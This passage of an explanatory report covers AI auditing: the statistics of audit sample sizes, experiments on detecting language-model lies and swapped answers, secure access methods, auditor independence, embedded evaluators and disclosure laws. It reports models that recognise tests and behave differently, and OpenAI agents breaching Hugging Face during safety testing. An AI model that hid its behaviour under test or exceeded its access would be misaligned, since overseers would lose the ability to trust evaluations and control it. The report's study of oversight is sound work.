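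Brundage and colleagues use these differences to define four levels of assurance. At the lowest, an auditor might spend three weeks querying a model and report finding no evidence that it can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. Such an audit would miss abilities that only skilled prompting brings out, and any deliberate concealment. At the second level, auditors work for months and rely mainly on direct evidence. They can detect that a company reported only its favourable test results, but not that it hid a whole system from them. The two highest levels are meant to catch most deception, but Brundage and colleagues judged in January 2026 that neither was yet feasible. They roughly estimate that an audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 at the lowest level and $1 million or more at the second.

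Casper and colleagues show that deeper access gives auditors more techniques. But their paper is a survey and does not measure how much any particular audit would gain, and the gain may be small for some questions.

### How many queries an auditor needs

Consider a lending model that approves 50% of applicants from one group and 45% from another. An auditor with black-box access submits *n* randomly chosen applications from each group and compares the approval rates. Chance affects which applications end up in the sample, so the observed gap will differ somewhat from the true gap of 5 percentage points. The standard error measures the typical size of that difference:

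standard error = √(0.50 × 0.50 / *n* + 0.45 × 0.55 / *n*) = √(0.4975 / *n*)

With 100 applications per group, the standard error is about 7.1 points, and the 95% margin of error is 1.96 times that, or about 14 points. Even if the auditor observed a gap of exactly 5 points, the result would be consistent with anything from a 9-point advantage for the second group to a 19-point advantage for the first. With 2,000 applications per group, the standard error falls to about 1.6 points and the margin to about 3. The same observation would then put the gap between roughly 2 and 8 points, and the auditor could say with reasonable confidence that the model favours the first group.

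Precise estimates require many queries because the margin of error shrinks only with the square root of their number. A margin of 1 point would take about 19,000 applications per group. A company that allows an auditor only 200 queries therefore makes an inconclusive result very likely for a gap of this size.

The margin of error comes from the choice of applicants, so seeing the model's weights would not reduce it directly. Seeing them would help indirectly if the auditor could then run the model without limit, but the auditor would still need enough realistic applications.

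An auditor can save queries by submitting each application twice and changing only the applicant's group. If the decision changed in 5% of pairs, always in the same direction, 2,000 pairs would give a margin of error of about 1 percentage point. But this test only shows whether the model reacts to the group label. It misses a gap between groups that arises because the model penalises postcodes where one group mostly lives.

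### An experiment on access, data and computing power

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), Goyal, Cen and Ho tested how much access, data and compute each help an auditor. They simulated auditors with small neural networks called probes. A probe takes in whatever the auditor is allowed to see of the audited model and gives a verdict.

The researchers varied access, data and compute. The lowest level of access covered only the model's output. Higher levels added its scores or probabilities, and then its hidden layers (those between input and output), starting with the one nearest the output. The researchers measured data by the number of queries, or of recorded exchanges with a language model, and compute by the probe's size in adjustable parameters. They trained probes at every combination of the three and tested them on cases held out of training.

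A level curve connects combinations of resources, such as access and queries, that give equally good audits, much as a contour line on a map connects points of equal height. If one curve passes through both "much access, few queries" and "little access, many queries", an auditor can replace access with queries. If adding a resource never improves the result, the auditor does not need more of it.

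| | Fairness gap | Manipulated answers | Lie detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | How much do average predictions differ between two groups? | Has the developer passed off the response to some other input as the real one? | Did the language model lie? |
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B |
| Data | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | 100 to 3,000 exchanges per model |
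| Probe size (parameters) | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | About 1,200 to 30,000 |
| Measure | Mean absolute error | AUROC | AUROC |

Mean absolute error is the average distance between the probe's estimate and the true gap, so lower is better. AUROC is the chance that the probe gives a higher suspicion score to a randomly chosen lie (or manipulated answer) than to a randomly chosen honest answer. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

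For the fairness gap, the number of queries and the size of the probe mattered more than access. Among probes with at least 10,000 parameters, more queries reduced the error by 4 to 10 percentage points. Larger probes reduced it by 2 to 10 points, depending on the number of queries, and more access reduced it by only 1 to 3 points. Access mattered less for the same reason as in the lending example. A fairness gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so the outputs already contain the information the auditor needs.

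Access mattered most for detecting manipulated answers. In this task, a dishonest developer receives the auditor's query but returns the model's response to a similar input, on which the model made the opposite decision with about the same confidence. Probes that received only the decision scored about 0.50, regardless of their size or the number of queries. On average, access to the raw score added 0.08, the last hidden layer 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing and the first layer 0.05. Beyond about 100 queries per model, more data helped little.

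These gains bring the average to only about 0.7, though that average includes probes with just one query per model. The result also depends on how carefully the developer cheats. When the researchers picked the substitute input without matching its confidence, they could detect the substitution almost perfectly from the raw score alone. A developer might also invent the activations, and Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that catching this would require a sophisticated probe and consistency checks across many samples.

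### Trading access for data

For lie detection, the researchers used recorded exchanges in which a language model had to say whether a simple statement was true, such as that Bishkek is the name of a city. Some instructions asked for a truthful answer and others told the model to deceive. The researchers counted a reply as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement that it otherwise judged correctly. The probes received the question and the reply but not the instructions.

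Adding the hidden layer nearest the output raised AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. Increasing the number of exchanges from 100 to 3,000 raised it by about 0.17 without hidden layers but only about 0.06 with them. Using probes 25 times as large added at most 0.035, even with 3,000 exchanges.

More data can replace some access, but how much depends on the model. The table compares the average AUROC of the largest probes when they use a little data and one hidden layer with their average when they use 30 times as much data and no hidden layers. In both columns, the probes also use the reply text and its word probabilities.

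| Model | 100 exchanges, one hidden layer | 3,000 exchanges, no hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.849 | 0.883 |
| Gemma | 0.930 | 0.932 |
| Llama | 0.936 | 0.915 |
| Qwen | 0.983 | 0.884 |

An auditor of Mistral would gain more from the extra exchanges than from access to the missing layer, while for Gemma the choice would hardly matter. For Qwen, the extra exchanges don't come close to making up for the missing layer. A rule that sets one level of access for every company would therefore give some auditors more than they need and others too little. Goyal and colleagues recommend that rules specify access, data and compute together for each type of audit. This would also give auditors room to negotiate, since a company that refuses to show its model's internals might still agree to more queries. But no number of queries would help an auditor who sees only the decisions and wants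 to know whether the developer has swapped them.

The lie detectors did much worse on unfamiliar kinds of lies. With the most data and full access, AUROC averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie in the training data and 0.67 on other kinds, such as falsely denying knowledge to a user with harmful intentions. When the lie consisted of picking a different option in a dangerous multiple-choice question, the scores were 0.49 for Llama and 0.47 for Mistral, no better than chance. An auditor who knew only the 0.99 figure would therefore badly overestimate the detectors. For probes with hidden layers, more data made performance on new kinds of lies slightly worse on average. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes had partly learned to detect the instruction to deceive, which could leave traces in the activations.

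Simulated audits also leave out much of what makes real ones difficult. To train and score their probes, the researchers needed every level of access and the right answers. For the fairness task they trained on 1,155 models whose gaps they had measured, while a real auditor may have only one model, whose gap is unknown. Most of the audited models were tiny classifiers with five inputs. The scores are lower bounds, because a better method might achieve more with the same resources. None of the tasks involved searching for a rare, dangerous behaviour, which is where Casper and colleagues' case for deeper access is strongest, and none gave the auditor access to training data, documents or staff. The study is good evidence that the value of access varies by task, but its exact figures are a poor guide to how much access an auditor should request from a frontier developer.

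### Why companies refuse access

Companies worry first that giving auditors access will expose trade secrets. Even the probabilities a model outputs can reveal its size and parts of its design, according to Charnock and colleagues, and auditors who work for several companies might unintentionally pass know-how from one to another. Privacy is another objection, because training data can include personal information, some of which outsiders have extracted through ordinary queries. Privacy law may also restrict what a company can share.

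The security objection to giving auditors deeper access is that attackers could use the same tools. A version of the model that doesn't refuse requests could help someone plan a cyberattack, and an attacker could use details of the safety filters to evade them. Anyone who stole the weights could run the model without safeguards. Companies also point out that supervising auditors takes staff time and can delay a release.

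These objections are reasonable, but most apply only to careless access. Casper and colleagues note that employees may pose a greater risk to trade secrets than auditors do, because AI companies regularly recruit each other's researchers. Several methods let an auditor see more while limiting what can leak, though each still hides something from the auditor.

### Secure rooms and staged access

A company can let auditors work at its offices, on its own machines, under a confidentiality agreement. Casper and colleagues compare this with nuclear inspections, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries. Brundage and colleagues point to company mergers, where a "clean team" examines sensitive files in an isolated "clean room" and takes no part in decisions that could exploit them.

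On-site review can give an auditor the weights, the documents and the staff. But outsiders see none of the evidence, and the company still controls what is in the room. The outside researchers who reviewed how OpenAI's agents breached the AI platform Hugging Face, for instance, worked at OpenAI's offices but could not query the main model involved, as Goyal and colleagues recount. (Auditors who work inside a company permanently also raise questions about independence.)

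Under staged access, an auditor sees more of a system when the risk is higher. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels, which they relate to the standards for "appropriate" access in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The first combines black-box access with minimal information and might suit a minor update. The second adds access to some of the internals and provides substantial information, for models with significantly greater capabilities. The third gives white-box access and comprehensive information, and might suit a model whose release depends on the evaluation. At the lower levels, the auditor would miss anything that can be found only in the withheld internals. Someone also has to decide in advance that an update is minor, perhaps before anyone has tested it thoroughly.

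Companies can also use technical means to control access. An auditor might send an analysis to the company's servers, which run it on the real model and return only the result. In one proposal, the auditor first develops the tests on a mock model and mock data, which it can use without restrictions. The auditor never holds the real model's weights, but the company has to screen the requests because some combinations of results would let a recipient reconstruct the weights. Casper and colleagues therefore want a procedure for settling disputes over what an auditor may request. Without one, a company could cite security to reject an awkward request, and outsiders would not know whether the concern was genuine.

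*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes audits that run inside secure hardware, a protected part of a processor. The hardware issues a signed record that identifies the model and test conditions and confirms that nobody altered the results. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried a related system, though Brundage and colleagues report that it has so far run only on small models that are not in commercial use. People who rely on the record must trust the hardware, but not the auditor's staff or computers. The record covers only models that the company loaded.

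### Cryptographic proofs

A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical way to convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In principle, it lets a company answer an auditor's question about a secret model without showing the model to anyone. Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, built a system called ZKAudit that works as follows:

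1. The company publishes a commitment to its training data and its final weights. A commitment is a kind of digital fingerprint, which reveals nothing about the contents but prevents the company from changing them later.
2. The company publishes a proof that it obtained those weights by training on that data.
3. Someone asks a question that a computer can answer from the data and weights, such as whether any training image closely resembles a photographer's work.
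4. The company computes the answer privately and publishes it with a proof that it used the committed data and weights.

Anyone can then check the proofs, so the public does not have to trust the company or an auditor. Checking a proof takes about 10 milliseconds, but producing the proofs for one step of training on a single image took between 47.5 and 328 seconds, depending on the numerical precision.

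The costs were still modest for small models. A copyright check on a set of 1,020 flower photographs cost $108. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues also tested whether a film recommender was ranking an item lower than it should, which requires estimating the item's position among the others. An estimate within 5 percentage points took 600 samples and cost $0.42, and one within 1 point took 14,979 samples and cost $10.59. By the square-root rule, five times the precision takes about 25 times the samples.

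ZKAudit keeps the weights and data secret but reveals the model's architecture (the arrangement of its layers), which some companies also consider a trade secret. It does not protect against manipulated training data, because the proof shows only that the company trained on the data it committed to. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) shows that a certificate can also mislead about performance, because many such schemes verify a model's results only on a fixed set of test data, not on the new data it receives in use.

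The main practical obstacle to zero-knowledge audits is model size. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues worked with small image classifiers and a simple recommender, and *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* still describes zero-knowledge proofs as computationally prohibitive for language models with tens of billions of parameters. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, places proofs of training at the prototype stage. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends full zero-knowledge audits for occasional checks where people want to trust only the cryptography and be able to verify the evidence again later. It recommends sampling for systems that make decisions constantly, and secure hardware where people are willing to trust the manufacturer.

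Even an affordable proof would answer only a question that somebody thought to ask and that a computer can answer from the data and the weights. It could not show whether managers ignored a warning before release, but an auditor reading files in a secure room might find the warning by accident.

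## Whether an auditor's findings can be relied on

An auditor with good access can still reach the wrong conclusion. Even a correct finding from a test that went perfectly often means less than readers think.

### What a clean result shows

Suppose an auditor runs 1,000 test conversations with a customer-service chatbot, and it never reveals another customer's data. Perhaps it never would. Or perhaps it does so occasionally and the auditor was lucky. If the chatbot fails with probability *p* in each conversation, the chance of *n* clean conversations in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The auditor can work out how high *p* could be before that much luck became implausible, which by convention means a chance below 5%:

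(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n* when *n* is large

If an auditor finds no failures in n test conversations, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 1,000 clean conversations, the bound is about 3 in 1,000. If a chatbot has 200,000 conversations a day, that perfect test result does not rule out 600 failures a day. Lowering the bound to 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 clean conversations. Outside testers of frontier models may struggle to run that many in the short time they get, because they often share a single connection with a cap on queries, as Axios reported in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026).

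The calculation also assumes that the test conversations are independent and representative. If the auditor wrote 50 scenarios and reworded each one 20 times, and all the versions of a scenario pass or fail together, the auditor really has 50 results, and the upper bound is about 6%. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) points out that real-world tasks do not come from standardised test sets, so evaluators have to assume that their tasks are representative. A model may also do much better in real use than in a test. A test of dangerous abilities therefore shows the least a model can do, and someone with more time or better tools may get more out of it.

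### Who pays and who chooses

A company that pays for its audit can usually choose the auditor, and sometimes which results to use. Suppose a chatbot fails in 1% of conversations. An auditor who samples 100 conversations has a 37% chance of seeing no failures. If the company commissions five such audits, the chance that at least one finds no failures is about 90%. The company can then publish only that audit without making a false statement. Brundage and colleagues want standard contract terms to stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors in this way.

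The best evidence that payment affects findings comes from outside AI. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, describes a two-year experiment in Gujarat, India, where factories chose and paid private auditors to measure their pollution. The auditors systematically reported readings just below the legal limit, although true emissions were typically higher. For some of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had some of the readings checked. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then cut their pollution. Because the researchers made several changes at once, the experiment does not isolate the effect of payment. Pollution readings are also easier to recheck than a judgement about whether an AI model is safe.

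The evidence from AI consists mostly of individual cases. Raji and colleagues cite Google's dismissal of researchers on its own AI team after blocking them from publishing criticism of large language models. They also cite ORCAA's audit of HireVue's screening software. Critics accused HireVue of misrepresenting the results, so even an honest auditor can lose control of how the findings are presented.

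But some auditors harshly criticize the companies that pay them. In 2018, under pressure from Congress and civil rights groups, Facebook commissioned a civil rights audit led by Laura Murphy, a former official of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). Her team's final report called some of the company's decisions "significant setbacks for civil rights". Murphy had a reputation to protect among the groups that had demanded the audit and would read it. A testing firm that hopes for repeat business and writes for a client's managers has less reason to be frank. Findings that the auditee paid for therefore deserve closer scrutiny, but the payment is hardly a reason to dismiss them.

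### What the auditor examines

A company can influence an audit by deciding what it covers, even without influencing the auditor's judgement. Murphy's audit of Facebook covered only the United States, at a time when the company's human rights record elsewhere was under heavy scrutiny. When Facebook commissioned a separate human rights assessment in India, rights groups accused its executives of delaying and narrowing the report. According to Brundage and colleagues, AI developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses non-public information.

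Auditors may also come to focus on what is easy to measure. Raji and colleagues note that critics have made this complaint about Twitter, Facebook and HireVue, whose focus on fairness drew attention away from privacy, misinformation and whether the product works. An auditor could correctly report that a video-interview tool passes men and women at equal rates, even if its scores predict job performance no better than chance.

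Selective evidence can mislead even an auditor who has no ties to the company. The US Food and Drug Administration has largely deferred to companies' own benchmarks when assessing medical devices that use AI, and these benchmarks rely on limited data from past cases. The standards agency NIST tested commercial face recognition for years without measuring differences between demographic groups. It began measuring them only after outside researchers published the Gender Shades audit. It then found that Asian and African American people were up to 100 times more likely than white men to be misidentified.

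### The lack of agreed standards

Two competent and honest auditors can disagree about the same system because they test different things. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, says that assessors structure their research differently because they lack technical standards, which makes results hard to compare. A legislature can settle the method for some narrow questions, as New York City did when it specified the details of a bias audit for hiring tools, but nobody yet knows what the method should be for the largest risks.

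Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of auditing frontier companies is premature because the companies do not make structured, standardised claims about safety that an auditor could cleanly verify or refute. There is no settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies do report scores on alignment benchmarks, which are meant to test whether a model behaves as its developer intends, but it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the model to do well on them. An auditor could therefore confirm every score without making the public better informed about the risk.

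*Who Audits the Auditors?*, a 2022 field scan, is still the most extensive attempt to find out how auditors work. It identified 438 people at 189 organisations who did audits or closely related work. It then used interviews with ten leaders in the field to design a survey, which went to contacts at all 189 organisations and received 152 responses.

Only 56 of the survey's respondents (37%) had taken part in an audit of an AI system. Twelve respondents described themselves as first-party auditors, 16 as second-party and 11 as third-party, and they could choose more than one role. The respondents included 96 researchers and 65 advocates but only three regulators. The survey is therefore a better guide to what people near the field wanted than to how audits usually went. Eight of the ten interviews were with first- or second-party auditors, who have some interest in describing their work favourably.

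Even so, the researchers concluded that claims that a system has been audited are hard to verify without clear standards, and may make harm worse. One interviewee, Meredith Whittaker of the AI Now Institute, said that AI auditing "isn't really a thing at this point". The researchers recommended mandatory independent audits against clearly defined standards, with key findings disclosed for peer review. They also wanted the people most likely to be harmed to take part in audits, and some formal evaluation of auditors. The scan predates ChatGPT, and many more organisations now test language models. But the complaints of Cotra and the Frontier Model Forum suggest that agreement on methods has not kept up.

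### Models that change or recognise a test

An auditor examines a model on particular dates. Afterwards, engineers may adjust the model, connect it to new tools or replace a filter, and users find new uses for it. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks. In the chatbot example, the bound of 3 in 1,000 applies to the version the auditor tested and may not hold for the next one.

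One proposal is that each finding state the conditions under which it holds and lapse when those conditions change. Auditors would periodically review slow-moving matters such as governance, do extra reviews after a new release or a serious incident, and monitor fast-changing parts of the system automatically. This is sensible but expensive, and it gives the company a say in what counts as a major change unless the auditor can see every change.

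A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Evaluation Awareness* describes this ability as increasingly common among frontier models. It matters for governance because the safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind tie decisions about deployment and safeguards to risk thresholds, and the companies use evaluations to judge whether a model has reached them. In an interview for the legal site Lawfare, Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discussed the related "Volkswagen problem" of making safety evaluations proof against deception. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected laboratory emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them.

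Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software that detected emissions tests, while an AI model might behave differently under test without anybody at the company intending it. In either case, the test results don't represent ordinary use, and running more tests of the same kind doesn't help. Ten thousand runs without a failure give a very precise estimate only of how the model behaves when it detects a test. Auditors can compare test results with records of ordinary use or examine the model's internals, but neither approach yet gives them a simple way to correct a score.

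### Audit-washing

Goodman and Tréhu argue in the German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* that weak audits do harm if they persuade people to stop asking questions. They compare audit-washing with "greenwashing", where a company takes cosmetic steps to look environmentally responsible. They think the main danger comes from audits without clear standards, because a company can claim credit for passing without having done the work.

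One example is a privacy assessment that Google submitted under a settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission. Such assessments compare a company's practices with its own goals. Google's suggested perfect compliance, although courts had made several rulings against the company during the same period, including some suggesting that it had violated federal wiretapping law. The assessment had the formal safeguard of an outside assessor, who had signed off on it.

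A company can also mislead people with a true finding. The face recognition company Clearview AI advertised that it was 100% accurate across all demographic groups according to the ACLU's accuracy methodology. As Raji and colleagues point out, this did not address how Clearview had collected its photographs of faces, which had led to legal action in several places. Anyone who took the accuracy figure as a general endorsement would have misunderstood it, and Clearview had a strong incentive not to correct them.

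Goodman and Tréhu propose that audits specify who conducts them, what they cover, why they are done, and what method and standard they use. This would not stop a company from commissioning a weak audit, but it would make the weakness easier to spot. For example, a reader who knows that Google's assessor compared the company with its own goals can judge the findings accordingly.

### Do AI audits become rituals?

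In *The Audit Society* (1997), Michael Power, a professor of accounting, examined the rapid spread of auditing in Britain during the 1980s and 1990s. He argued that auditors can seldom inspect everything an organisation does, so they inspect its systems for controlling what it does. The organisation learns to produce records that auditors can check. The audit may then have little connection to the real work, or the work may change to suit the audit. Either way, the report comforts outsiders but gives them little information with which to judge for themselves. Power called such audits "rituals of verification". He also observed that when audits fail, people tend to demand more auditing and seldom question whether auditing was the right response.

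Google's privacy assessment fits this description closely. Many process-oriented AI audits would too, if the auditor never finds out whether the company's procedures have changed a product. The field's commercial direction gives Power's view some further support. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) predicts that traditional auditing firms, standards bodies, share prices and venture capital will shape the field. Firms that already make their living checking management systems will probably want to check AI companies the same way.

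The description of audits as comforting rituals fits technology-oriented audits less well, because an auditor who queries a model can find something that nobody at the company knew or wanted to know. It doesn't fit the audit of Facebook either, which gave the company's critics detailed material to use. A useful check is whether the auditor could have reached a different conclusion, and whether readers could tell if the auditor had. Gender Shades passes this check, unlike a certificate with no stated method or threshold. Findings are harder to rely on when models can recognise tests, because a model could then behave differently in a product test than in ordinary use.

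Power's observation about failure has held up fairly well. OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face during safety testing in July 2026. By September, the leaders of several frontier companies were calling for outside evaluators to work inside their firms, which means more auditing. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders who tested only the finished model could not have caught the incident, because it arose much earlier in development. More auditing is a reasonable response to a failure if it covers what the previous audits missed.

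### Accrediting and overseeing auditors

Other industries have tried to make auditors more reliable by regulating them. Raji and colleagues surveyed audit systems in fields such as finance, environmental protection, transport and health care. Nearly all had specific standards defining what the auditor was to examine, and all gave auditors some way to get confidential information. The systems differed in who chose and paid the auditor, how the auditor was protected against retaliation, what qualifications auditors needed, and what had to happen after the audit. Raji and colleagues conclude that turning to audits is unlikely to make companies accountable unless these arrangements also get attention.

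Accreditation would let a regulator or professional body exclude incompetent auditors and withdraw approval from those who sign off on bad work. Brundage and colleagues propose tiered certifications for auditors of frontier AI, with endorsements for specialities. They also want a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees the auditors of US public companies. The government would approve the non-profit's standards. The non-profit could revoke an auditor's accreditation, which would give auditors a reason not to go easy on clients.

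The difficulty is that an accreditor needs to know what good work looks like. If nobody has a settled method for measuring a risk, an examination for auditors can test their knowledge of procedure but not much else. Strict requirements could also favour large accounting firms over small research groups that know more about the technology. Brundage and colleagues want a waiting period for people who move between AI companies and audit firms, in either direction. This would reduce conflicts of interest, but it would also keep some of the best-qualified people out of a field that is short of them. (Brundage himself was a senior adviser at OpenAI before founding a non-profit to promote independent audits.)

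Public inspectors avoid the problem of payment, but there are few of them. Raji and colleagues note that US regulators lacked the capacity to audit algorithms, and that a bill introduced in 2022 would have added 75 staff to the Federal Trade Commission to do this work. In other industries, public inspectors tend to respond to complaints or signs of risk instead of examining everyone, seemingly because their capacity is limited.

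### Four levels of assurance

The four assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues propose are meant to show readers how much an auditor relied on a company's claims without verifying them. For example, an auditor might have to decide whether to believe a company's statement that it has no internal model more capable than the ones it sells.

At level 1, the auditor would mostly have to accept the statement. The audit relies heavily on information from the company and mainly concerns the properties of a particular system, so an honest auditor would list the statement among the report's assumptions. Brundage and colleagues describe this level as the peak of current practice and recommend it as a starting point for frontier AI generally.

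At level 2, the auditor would look for evidence, for instance by interviewing staff and comparing the statement with records of how the company used its computing power. The audit would cover risks across the company and rely less on what managers say, but the auditor could still miss a thoroughly hidden model. Brundage and colleagues recommend this level as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

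At level 3, the auditor would have to assume still less and examine all the relevant systems and processes. The auditor might, for example, want evidence of computing use that did not come from the company's own records. At level 4, the auditor could rule out any deception large enough to matter. Rozenshtein and Brundage call the top of the scale "treaty-grade verification", the kind of confidence a government would want before relying on a rival's promise. Brundage and colleagues call for research and early pilots to make levels 3 and 4 feasible.

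The levels would help readers of audit reports, who often cannot tell a week of queries from a months-long investigation, and would discourage companies from advertising one as the other. But the levels mainly measure protection against deception. An auditor at level 4 could establish beyond doubt that a company had run all its tests and reported them honestly, but the tests could still be poor measures of the danger. Many of the paper's co-authors work for organisations that assess frontier models, including METR and Apollo Research, which gives them expertise but also an interest in a larger market for audits.

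### Evaluators inside companies

Since September 2026, the most prominent remedy has been the embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside an AI company with access like an employee's. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to the idea that month and compared it to banking regulators sometimes placing supervisors inside banks. An embedded evaluator can observe a model during training, follow the decisions about its release and talk to the people who made them. This should make it much harder for a company to tailor its account of events for the auditor.

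In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, had begun to receive such access. The evaluators are to see material the company considers too sensitive to publish and share reasoned conclusions about it. Anthropic says the evaluators need expertise and independence, so they cannot hold equity in the company. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six team members use Anthropic's equipment and offices, and that Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

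*Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Aswad, 2026) asks whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight. The answer may depend on the evaluator. The first that Anthropic named was the consultancy Accenture, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for the work. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. Anthropic will pay for the evaluations directly, though it says that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Accenture is also a major customer of Anthropic, as the largest user of its programming tool, Claude Code.

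On the day of the Accenture announcement, more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations published an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). One condition is that an evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with the company, which Accenture clearly fails to meet. The letter also asks companies to:

- use several evaluators with different expertise, and let them report disagreements;
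- let evaluators publish findings and evidence, with redactions only for a few stated reasons and within a time limit;
- protect evaluators from retaliation, including the loss of funding;
- give them the same access as senior staff who do comparable work.

METR looks more independent than Accenture, but Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is too small for the job, that Anthropic can revoke its authority at will, and that its staff are too close to the people they evaluate. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally be considered to have a conflict of interest. Sharing an office for months is likely to strengthen such ties. The comparison with banking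 is weak here because a bank cannot remove its regulator's supervisors.

These objections show that METR is not a regulator, but its findings could still be right. Close contact with a company gives an evaluator reasons to be lenient, but also a much better chance of noticing what the company has overlooked or hidden. Which effect is stronger probably depends on the terms of the arrangement. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the arrangement may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. Apollo proposes that evaluators try to verify or refute specific safety claims by the developer, which would partly answer Cotra's complaint that there is nothing definite to audit. Apollo hopes to become an embedded evaluator itself, so it is not a neutral judge of the idea.

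Other companies may offer less access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also pledged employee-level access. But the agreements OpenAI signed with four assessors in November fall short of that, Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. He still welcomes the agreements and thinks the assessors were well chosen.

Auditors may not reach a firm answer even with generous access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were significantly uncertain about what it showed.

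## What laws require audits to disclose

By December 2026 several governments had passed laws on what companies must disclose about their AI systems, and some of these laws require audits. New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that screens job applicants. The EU's Digital Services Act covers the largest online platforms and search engines, which use AI to recommend and remove content. The EU's AI Act covers AI systems directly. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* apply to frontier developers. Six companies have also signed a voluntary accord with the White House.

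| Regime, and status in December 2026 | Who audits, against what | Who gets the full report | What the public gets | What the company may withhold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local Law 144: enforced since July 2023 | An independent auditor measures results by sex and by race or ethnicity, with no pass mark | Whoever hired the auditor | A summary on the employer's website | Everything outside the summary |
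| Digital Services Act: in force | An independent firm, against the platform's duties under the Act | The European Commission and a national regulator | The report, within three months | Confidential information and anything that would endanger security or users |
| AI Act, high-risk systems: postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | Usually the provider itself, against the Act's requirements | Authorities that ask for the file | A database entry for most stand-alone systems | The technical file |
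| SB 53: in force since January 2026 | No audit required | No audit report | The company's own framework and reports | Trade secrets and security-sensitive details |
| Illinois Act: audits from January 2028 | An independent firm, against the Act and the company's own framework | The company | A summary and a redacted report, within 30 days | Trade secrets and security-sensitive details |
| White House accord: voluntary | An external auditor or evaluator, against the company's own controls | A committee of the company's board | No promise of publication | Everything |

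### New York City's hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 was the first law to make companies conduct and publish bias audits of commercial algorithms, according to *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024). The city began enforcing it on 5 July 2023, CIO Dive reported. Before an employer uses an automated tool to help decide whom to hire or promote, an independent auditor must have tested the tool within the past year. The auditor cannot have helped to build or use the tool, and cannot have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. It is still a second-party audit, because the employer or the vendor normally pays for it.

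The employer then posts a summary on its website with the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group and how each group fared. The employer doesn't have to send anything to the city or show the auditor's full report to anyone outside the company.

The main figure in the summary is the impact ratio, which compares each group with the most successful one:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group

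If an employer's tool assesses 1,000 women and 1,000 men and selects 400 of the women and 600 of the men, the selection rates are 40% and 60%, and the impact ratio for women is 0.40 / 0.60 ≈ 0.67. US enforcement agencies have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no such threshold, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.67 and keep using the tool without breaching this law, although doing so may well expose it to a lawsuit under another law.

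Readers need the rest of the summary to interpret the ratio. Selection rates of 4% and 6% also give 0.67, but the gap is then 2 percentage points instead of 20. If the tool had assessed only 50 women and 50 men and selected 20 of the women and 30 of the men, the ratio would still be 0.67, but the 95% margin of error on the 20-point gap would be about 19 points, so the tool might treat the two groups almost equally. Readers can calculate this margin because the summary includes the numbers of applicants.

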